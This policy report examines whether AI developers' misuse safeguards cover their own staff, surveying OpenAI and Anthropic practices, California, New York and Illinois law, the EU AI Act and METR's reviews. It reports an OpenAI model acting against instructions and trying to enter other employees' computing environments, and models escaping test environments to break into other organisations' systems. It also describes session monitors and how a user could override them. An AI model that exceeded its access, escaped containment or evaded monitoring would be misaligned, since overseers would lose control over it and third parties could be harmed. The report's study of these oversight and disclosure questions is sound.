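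OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. The replays could not reproduce the original conditions exactly, so they are only rough evidence.

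OpenAI then restored limited access. It wrote on 20 July that it had done so several weeks earlier and had seen no serious circumvention since. The episode is good evidence that the company will take a model away from its own staff and add safeguards to a version that customers do not have.

These safeguards would do little against a malicious employee. When the monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This protects an honest employee from a model that acts against instructions, but an employee who had asked for something harmful could tell the model to carry on, unless the alert also went to someone else.

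### From first snapshot to release

The table lists each stated safeguard under the stage where it begins. It combines measures from different models and dates, so no single model necessarily had all of them.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teams that build and test it | Weight security; monitoring of training data | No live internet access during frontier training |
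| Before wider staff use | A limited group | 24-hour alignment review for Mythos Preview; short review and limited rollout for Model 2 | Review between research and staff use |
| Staff use | Many employees | Sampled monitoring of agents; biology screening on much internal traffic; no capabilities research for 14 days after training | Monitors for coding agents and long-running models |
| Selected customers | Vetted partners | Vetting of partners; some classifiers lifted | Misuse safeguards for models rated High in biology or cybersecurity |
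| General release | Any customer | Fable 5's additional classifiers | Misuse safeguards for models rated High in biology or cybersecurity |

Apart from Anthropic's biology screening, most safeguards that begin before release guard against the model's own behavior. Model 2 has stopped at the third row, so safeguards that begin in the last two rows may never apply to it.

The third stage can last much longer than the 24-hour review. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement, so staff use began by about 24 February. According to *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, Anthropic regarded the model as publicly deployed from 7 April, even though only selected customers could use it. The *Alignment Risk Update*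 has the same date, so outsiders got that analysis after staff had been using the model for at least six weeks.

Google DeepMind is harder to place on this timeline because neither its work with METR nor its answers to the Future of Life Institute establish at what stage its misuse filters start to apply. Anyone assessing a claim by Google should check the relevant Gemini model card and the current Frontier Safety Framework to see which snapshot the company tested, whether the filters were on, and whether employees had already been using a different version.

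## What US laws make developers disclose about internal use

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from 1 January 2027. California does not require developers to disclose whether employees get the same safeguards as customers, and New York's text is nearly identical. The laws affect claims about staff safeguards mainly by penalising false statements about safety.

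### The companies and harms that SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duties on internal use apply almost entirely to large frontier developers.

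The threshold is set in computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If a developer learned to train a dangerous model using less computing power than the threshold, it could give that model to its whole staff without having to disclose anything about it to California. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

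The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so staff use counts. But the model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
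- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The first item covers an employee getting a model's help with a biological virus, but the second probably doesn't cover an employee personally directing a model through a cyberattack, because a human is overseeing the attack. The law therefore applies more clearly to a missing biology classifier on staff traffic than to a missing cyber classifier.

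### What the published framework must say about staff use

A large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website that describes how it approaches ten subjects. Three of them mention internal use or insiders:

- how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"
- how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties"
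- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Because the last item uses the word "including", a model that evades its overseers is only one example of the risk from internal use, and a complete description should also cover an employee who wants a weapon. However, the developer only has to describe its approach, so it could write that it relies on vetting and access controls and run no classifier on staff traffic. California's disclosure rule for model weights makes no exception for the engineers and researchers whom Anthropic excludes from its security standard, but a company can still describe security practices that would not stop them.

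Once a company has published its approach, however, it has to follow it.

The law does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the threshold could depend on how long staff use a model, how many tasks they give it or how much they rely on its output. A trial with 200 engineers might or might not count. They also describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company decides whether any of those changes was big enough to disclose. Maheshwari and colleagues likewise conclude that developers have wide discretion over what they report about internal use, and call the California and New York laws minimal.

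SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote that it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly".

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. Those accounts omitted 30% of the material changes and identified another third only vaguely. These figures are approximate because language models did much of the coding and only Zhu checked it by hand. Zhu's explanation is that California makes developers justify their revisions when it should make them list the changes. Readers need a list to notice that a promise has been removed.

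One of Zhu's examples concerns staff use. By late March 2025, before the law existed, Meta had replaced its framework file without changing the version number. In the new file's list of release types, "closed deployment" replaced "internal deployment". Zhu judged that only the terminology had changed, but anyone searching the new file for the old phrase could have missed the passage.

### Deployment reports and models that only staff use

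A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so it does not require the report for a model that only employees use. Anthropic does not have to publish one for Model 2 while it keeps the model in-house.

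Giving contractors access to a model doesn't necessarily count as deploying it, even if there are 50,000 of them. The law excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and the vendors' workers on Anthropic's feedback platforms were doing that work.

If the company later releases the model, its report doesn't have to describe how staff used the model before release or which safeguards applied to them. The only restrictions on use it must list are "generally applicable" ones, which most naturally means those customers face.

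### What California's emergency office receives

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. These summaries are not made public. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, and the law does not require the office to agree.

Kwon and Casper object that the office gets summaries without the underlying test results and cannot independently check them. The office must review the incident reports it receives, but the law does not require it to review the summaries. Officials may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. A company could therefore satisfy the law with a summary stating that half its staff had no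 biology classifier, and that summary might never be reviewed or passed on.

The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to personnel who need to know their contents. Legislators justified the secrecy by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety. That is a fair reason to hide the details of an unfixed gap, but a weaker reason to hide how many people a safeguard covers.

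Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state's reporting form has to ask whether the incident was associated with internal use. But the law's definition of an incident is narrow:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
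- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

The eleven months in which Anthropic's contractor platforms had no biology classifiers probably don't fit any of these, because the company found no harm and the cause was human error rather than a deceptive model. A developer can discover that a major safeguard has been off for most of a year without having to report it as an incident. The gap might appear in a later summary to the emergency office, but the public could not read that summary.

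Developers may also redact the documents they publish under the law to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules may not apply to Anthropic's risk reports, which it issues under its voluntary policy rather than to comply with the law, so Anthropic may not have to explain the caveats it blacked out in its list of security controls.

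### The ban on false or misleading statements

SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they handle it. A second ban, which applies only to large developers, covers such statements about implementing or complying with their frameworks.

The good-faith exception requires a developer to have been sincere and to have had reasonable grounds. An executive who sincerely believed that classifiers screened everyone, but had never asked, would meet the first condition and could fail the second.

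The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company that only just counts as large, that is:

$1,000,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.2% of a year's revenue

The fine would be a far smaller share for the leading developers. A lawsuit accusing a company of lying about weapons safeguards would probably hurt it more than the fine. The civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones are subject to the first ban but can't be fined under it.

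### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law's entry in the official code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives an effective date of 1 January 2027.

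The amendment replaced most of the original law with text close to California's. In the bill as introduced by the New York State Assembly (2026), the ten framework subjects, the definition of deployment, the bans on false statements and the good-faith exception are all but identical to SB 53. A model that only staff use again needs no public report. The differences mostly give the state more power:

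- A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework. In California it describes how it "approaches" them.
- A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services.
- The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. They remain exempt from public disclosure.
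- The office can write rules, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more.

New York's rule-making power could matter most for staff use. The state's office might be able to require developers by regulation to publish the share of employees' requests that classifiers screen, if it decided that this would serve safety and transparency. California's legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to require the same.

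New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The statement covers owners, offices and contacts. Kwon and Casper note that the state therefore learns which developers exist but not which models they use internally. They also consider it a weakness that the law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. This limit may not exclude much, because an internal model arguably falls under the law if employees use it in a New York office.

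The third law is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), or 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators modelled it on the other two laws. Large developers will send regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

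Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditors will assess whether a company complies with the law, which could include checking its framework's statements about staff against its actual practice. Neither of the other states requires an independent check of this kind. If the framework contains no claim about classifiers on staff traffic, though, auditors may have none to test.

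| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
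| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) named these three states as the ones with frontier AI laws.

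### The federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. In principle, that includes models they use only internally. But the bill enforces its rules by banning deployment, which it defines as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal model for years without the ban affecting it.

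Congress had three larger proposals before it in early December 2026, none of which had become law. The news outlet Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they are likely to reach staff use:

| Proposal | Main feature that bears on staff use | Likely effect |
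|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Would not itself prescribe safeguards for employees' requests |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | A model that stays inside the company might never need approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators could see staff use directly, if their remit includes it |

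The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That would help people harmed by a model that misbehaves, but an employee deliberately using a model to make a weapon is not an unintended action by the model. The Act looks like the strongest of the three on staff use, because only it would place outsiders where that use happens. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

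Developers have not pushed for much more disclosure. In December 2025, Anthropic proposed a federal law that would require companies to publish system cards when they deploy a model. The proposal's core elements include a ban on lying about compliance but no separate duty to disclose internal use.

### What the companies' compliance documents say about staff

OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which Zhu dates to 28 May 2026, to comply with SB 53. It also serves as a public summary for EU purposes. OpenAI writes that its risk process covers the models it releases, but covers internal models only "in some cases", which it does not specify, and only for risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

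California law requires a developer to disclose how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and gives a model that circumvents oversight as one example. The process OpenAI describes looks narrower than the law because it covers only that example. It would not cover an employee who asks a model for help with a pathogen and gets it, since the model is not circumventing oversight.

In its section on security, OpenAI writes that it screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors for anomalous activity. It also says it restricts unreleased models to authorised personnel, reviews that access regularly, and limits how fast people can send requests. These measures clearly apply to staff, and including contractors is better than leaving their vetting to vendors, as Anthropic did. But OpenAI presents the measures as protection for weights and other assets. It mentions classifiers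 only among its tools for monitoring models after launch, and never states in the document that misuse classifiers or a usage policy cover employees.

The choice of document also affects what California can enforce. Under SB 53, a company can face a penalty for failing to follow its frontier AI framework. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as that document, but its promise to have safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with strong hacking skills is in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI describes the two as complementary, but says the older *Preparedness Framework* may go beyond current legal requirements. If OpenAI broke the promise, the Attorney General would probably have to rely on the ban on false statements.

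Anthropic has made the same division between its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* and its Frontier Compliance Framework. Its public descriptions of the compliance framework list the risks covered, including weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by a model and harmful manipulation, as well as the protection of model weights and incident response, but they don't mention employees' use of the models. The law requires the framework itself to address internal use, so anyone assessing a claim by Anthropic should check whether "internal" in that text refers to misuse by people or misbehaviour by models.

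Readers can check only the latest version of Anthropic's framework. Zhu found that Anthropic had published four versions between December 2025 and July 2026 but had removed the first three from its hosting site. Anthropic's changelog lists revised risk levels and thresholds and small changes in terminology, and doesn't mention staff. SB 53 requires a company to publish a modified framework but not to keep the old one online.

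The contractor platforms ran without biology classifiers until April 2026, so SB 53 was in force for the last months of the gap. Whether the gap breached Anthropic's own framework depends on what the first two versions promised, and outsiders can no longer read them on that site. By Zhu's count, Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for five revisions of its voluntary policy, and it could easily do the same for the framework, which has legal force.

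Google is harder to assess because Zhu's collection contains separate legal documents for Anthropic and OpenAI but only the Frontier Safety Framework for Google DeepMind, which reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. This suggests that Google may also use the framework as its legal document, though it doesn't prove it. If so, California could enforce every promise in the framework, including any about staff. Readers could check whether it describes internal use beyond models evading oversight, and ask Google which document it relies on for SB 53.

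### If a company says its safeguards cover everyone

Suppose a large developer with 3,000 employees writes on its website that "production safeguards apply to all employees", but 12 vetted biology testers and 300 researchers use its models without the biology classifier that screens customers. To show that this statement violates SB 53, the Attorney General would have to prove several elements.

The statement has to come from a frontier developer. This company is one, and a post on its own website is clearly its statement. The company could more easily disown an engineer's remark on a personal account.

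The claim must also concern catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. A general claim about production safeguards probably qualifies, because those safeguards include a biology classifier meant to prevent help with biological weapons, the first harm on the law's list. It would not qualify if the safeguards only blocked spam. The models must also be above the computing threshold. This could be disputed if the researchers mostly use smaller ones.

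The claim about "all employees" is wrong for the 312 people who have exemptions. The company might answer that customers can get exemptions too, so exemptions are part of its production safeguards, and those safeguards do apply to everyone. But few people would understand the sentence that way, and the law bans misleading statements as well as false ones.

Materiality is less certain, because SB 53 doesn't define it. In other areas of US law, such as securities fraud, courts ask whether a reasonable person would have considered the information important. The exemption for the 12 testers alone would probably not meet that standard. Their work requires it, the company vetted them, and most readers would assume that such a group exists. The 300 researchers are a tenth of the workforce and need the exemption much less. Someone relying on the sentence to judge whether staff could get help with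 a weapon would want to know about them.

The good-faith exception might protect a company whose communications team asked the engineers responsible and got a wrong answer based on an outdated list. It would not protect the company if the executive who approved the statement had also approved exempting researchers from the classifier. The law doesn't specify whose knowledge counts when one team writes the statement and another controls the classifier.

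The sentence is probably unlawful if the 300 researchers were exempt and an executive knew, but probably lawful, though careless, if only the 12 testers were exempt. The company could have avoided the problem by ending the researchers' exemption and then writing that the biology classifier screens every employee except a small group of vetted testers.

The good-faith exception could matter for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which came out after SB 53 took effect. The report listed manual vetting of exempt users among the company's protections, but tens of thousands of contractors were exempt by accident. Anthropic appears not to have known about these exemptions, which supports good faith. Any dispute would be about whether Anthropic acted reasonably in describing the protection without having tested it on the contractor platforms.

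The same sentence would carry more risk in the company's framework, because failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation that the good-faith exception does not cover. If the company promised in the framework that classifiers screen all employees, the Attorney General would only have to show that some employees were not screened. An honest mistake might lower the penalty, which depends on severity, but would not excuse the breach.

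This gives company lawyers a reason to keep precise promises about staff out of the framework, and perhaps out of all public statements. Because the bans apply to what a developer says, a developer that never mentions whether classifiers cover its employees has made no false statement. A general account of how it manages internal risk may be enough for the framework.

### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois cannot have penalised anyone yet, because their laws had not taken effect by December 2026. In California, the Attorney General would have to seek any penalty through a civil suit, which would appear in court records. But if a developer sent the state's emergency office a late or empty summary and the office settled the matter by letter, the public would probably never learn of it. The office's first annual report, due from January 2027, will contain anonymised and combined information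 about safety incidents, but it does not have to cover internal-use summaries or false statements.

Zhu documents one possible lapse that outsiders can examine. xAI revised its framework on 30 June 2026, and Zhu found no changelog, post or other statement explaining why. Among other changes, a general criterion replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest in a test. If xAI is a large frontier developer and the revision was a "material modification", SB 53 required it to publish a justification by 30 July. SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", and Zhu tests for material changes to individual commitments, whereas the law concerns changes to the framework as a whole.

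## What EU law makes developers disclose about internal use

The EU's AI Act does not mention internal deployment, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model that only its developer's staff use. The law is clearer for a model that the developer also sells in the EU. If that developer signed the EU's Code of Practice, it must tell the regulator which versions are in use and how their safeguards differ. This is more than California requires, but very little of the information becomes public.

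### Models, systems and the point where duties begin

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A system is a model combined with the interface, tools and permissions that let people work with it, such as a coding agent. Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places a system on the EU market or puts it into service there. For general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, it mentions only placing on the market. Article 3 defines the two terms:

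- **Placing on the market** means making a model or system available on the EU market for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free.
- **Putting into service** means supplying a system for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union".

"Own use" fits an internal coding agent in a Dublin office quite well, but the duties that matter most here concern models. Providers of models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced ones, must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among these harms, so an employee getting a model's help with a virus is the kind of harm these duties address. Whether they apply to internal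 use therefore depends on whether a company can place a model on the market by giving it to its own staff.

### The argument that internal models are covered

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that it usually can. Pistillo, who also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. The argument has three steps:

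1. The developer builds its model into an internal tool, which makes the model part of a system. Nearly all useful internal work requires this.
2. It gives the tool to employees in the EU, which puts the system into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97, a model inside a system that its provider has put into service counts as placed on the market, so the duties for models apply.

A second route is to read "commercial activity" broadly, as the EU's deforestation regulation does by including use in a trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support this reading, because their examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes, an example Freshfields also lists. Pistillo has more doubts about this route because it would leave little difference between the Act's two terms.

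Recital 97 also exempts providers from the duties for models when they use their own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarises staff meetings might qualify, but one that writes a product's code or sorts job applications probably would not.

Frontier developers can hardly use this exception, because under the next sentence of the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore treats the absence of systemic risk as a third condition for the exception. On this reading, the Act covers Anthropic's internal-only Model 2 if employees in the EU use it.

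### The argument that they fall outside

Those who argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models used only internally can cite Article 2. It mentions "putting into service" only for systems, which suggests that giving a model to staff creates no obligations until the provider also places it on the market. Article 3(63) supports this reading because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

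The strongest language supporting coverage is also in a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but do not let a recital override an article. A developer's lawyer could also argue that the "relevant obligations" are only those the articles impose, so "always" adds no further obligations.

Pistillo replies that the Act would then, oddly, cover an internal system built on a narrow, weak model but exempt one built on the company's most capable model. That is a good reason to read the Act as covering both, though legislators sometimes leave such gaps. Pistillo still calls the question open, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts.

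A US company could also try to avoid these duties by keeping an internal model away from its EU offices and arguing that it never supplied the model for use in the EU. Article 2 covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, such as an agent in California that produces research used by colleagues in Dublin. But that rule concerns systems, and it is doubtful that it also triggers the duties that apply to models.

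### Research and testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems built and used solely for scientific research.

The first exemption was publicly disputed after OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of test environments in summer 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, though it is unclear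 whether an accidental escape counts as that.

Scannell and the official were discussing tests. An employee who uses a finished model for daily coding isn't testing it, and Pistillo thinks Article 2(8) stops applying when internal deployment begins. So someone could accept Scannell's view and still think the Act covers ordinary staff use.

The scientific exemption is harder to interpret because the Act does not define scientific research. The Act does distinguish it from "product-oriented" research, so Pistillo turns to the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific, and making a developer's chips run more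 efficiently would be product-oriented.

Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but still scientific, and EU data protection law counts privately funded and applied research as scientific. A developer could cite both points to argue that automated AI research is science. But the developer would still have to show that science was the model's only purpose, which would be difficult for a model used as a general working tool.

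| Who uses the model | Likely position | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team training and testing it | Outside the Act | Article 2(8) |
| Researchers who built it for one scientific experiment | Probably outside | Article 2(6) |
| Staff in an EU office, for everyday coding | Arguably covered | Article 3(11) and recital 97 |
| Only staff outside the EU | Unclear | Article 2(1) |
| Staff first, then customers in the EU | Covered, with duties that include development | Article 55 |

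### What signatories of the Code must report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models with systemic risk. The chapter's glossary defines use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so a company's own use counts.

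Signatories promise to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. They set out their reasoning in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Pistillo quotes several items from the required contents that bear on staff:

- how the company has used the model and expects it to be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models
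- which versions are on the market "and/or used", and how their systemic risks and the safeguards against them differ
- in outline, how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

The item on versions comes closer than anything in the US state laws to requiring developers to disclose which safeguards apply to their staff. A company that sold a model with a biology classifier but gave its engineers a version without one would have to describe the difference. It might avoid this by arguing that a "version" means a set of weights, which switching off a classifier does not change. Even a company that described the difference fully would not have to tell the AI Office how many employees use the unscreened version.

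The report is due before the provider places the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Staff may have been using the model for weeks by then, as they had with Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. If a company never releases a model and denies that internal use counts as placing it on the market, it has no deadline for sending a report.

Signatories must also report serious incidents. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a classifier was off for months without known harm, and a lapse like that doesn't obviously fit either category.

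The public sees much less than the AI Office. The Code asks signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories can leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken a safeguard.

The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about computing power and test results. The share of staff traffic that safeguards cover would be a good addition to their list, because a company can measure it and an inspector could verify it from the logs.

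### Who signed

Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* gives the main signatories:

| Developer | What it signed |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | The Code |
| xAI | Only the Safety and Security chapter |
| Meta | Nothing |

xAI's partial signature makes no difference here, because the reporting duties on internal use are in the chapter it signed. Meta still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it does. No Chinese developer appears among the signatories that Tech Policy Press names, although its list may not be complete.

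Google has said little in public about whether misuse safeguards cover its staff, but as a signatory of the Code it must tell the AI Office how the versions of Gemini in use differ. A journalist or legislator could ask Google whether its Model Reports describe any version that only employees use.

### The Commission's powers and its questions

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to take specific measures and seek fines of up to 3% of yearly turnover, which is $15 million for a company with revenue of $500 million.

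Companies also have reason to answer formal questions carefully. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". A vague sentence about safeguards that cover employees might carry little risk under this rule on a company's website, but could lead to a fine if the company gave it in reply to a formal question.

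The Commission first used these powers in late August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use once a model is available to the public. Developers' answers about theft could include information on insiders, but the monitoring question, as Euractiv describes it, does not cover use by staff.

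The Commission soon began asking about the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that its requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Uuk reports that by November the office was asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

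On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### What the investigations could settle

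How the Act affects internal use will depend on which legal theory the Commission chooses. Under the unnamed official's theory, the escape itself triggers the Act. The Act would then not apply to a model that stays inside the company, even if an employee gets dangerous help from it, because nothing has reached the EU market.

Bloomberg's sources described a broader theory, under which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission won on that ground, developers would have to show that they had assessed a model's risks before release, while their own staff were working with it. Those risks include help with biological weapons, so the Commission could reasonably ask whether a classifier screened staff requests and, if not, what replaced it.

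Both incidents happened during tests, so neither theory would necessarily settle whether the Act covers a tool like Model 2. The Commission could address that question more quickly by amending its guidelines to explain when "used for internal processes" includes a model that only employees can use. It could also formally ask developers what share of staff traffic their misuse classifiers screen, although a company that considers its internal models outside the Act might contest the request.

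## What people outside the company can check

Outsiders can check a claim about staff safeguards through published risk reports, external reviewers, security certificates, government evaluators, legislators' letters, whistleblowers and accidental disclosures. Survey answers help less because outsiders can't verify them, as do confidential state filings because outsiders can't read them. By early December 2026, none of these sources had provided a public figure for the share of staff requests that any developer screens with a misuse classifier.

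Outsiders have learned the most so far from risk reports, since Anthropic used one to disclose the gap on its contractor platforms. But they depend on the company to find a gap and publish it. Anthropic redacted one incident from the August report, and The Next Web says that disclosing the incident and having an external review would help settle its doubts.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

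METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025, when METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It published five more reviews and assessments of Anthropic in 2026:

| Published | Subject | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials |
| May | Automated research, in the February risk report | The report and non-public materials |
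| October | Misalignment, in the August risk report | The internal version of the report only |
| November | Automated research, in the August risk report | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data |
| November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data |

None of them was about misuse by employees. METR's two reviews of the August report did not cover the part in which Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap.

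Outside reviewers with access can catch flaws in a company's evidence. In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not given adequate evidence that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's sample size and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A reviewer this careful might well notice if a figure for safeguard coverage left out contractors.

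METR's comments also affect what the public reads. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined versions of the report from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match the March version. METR found the evidence in that version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

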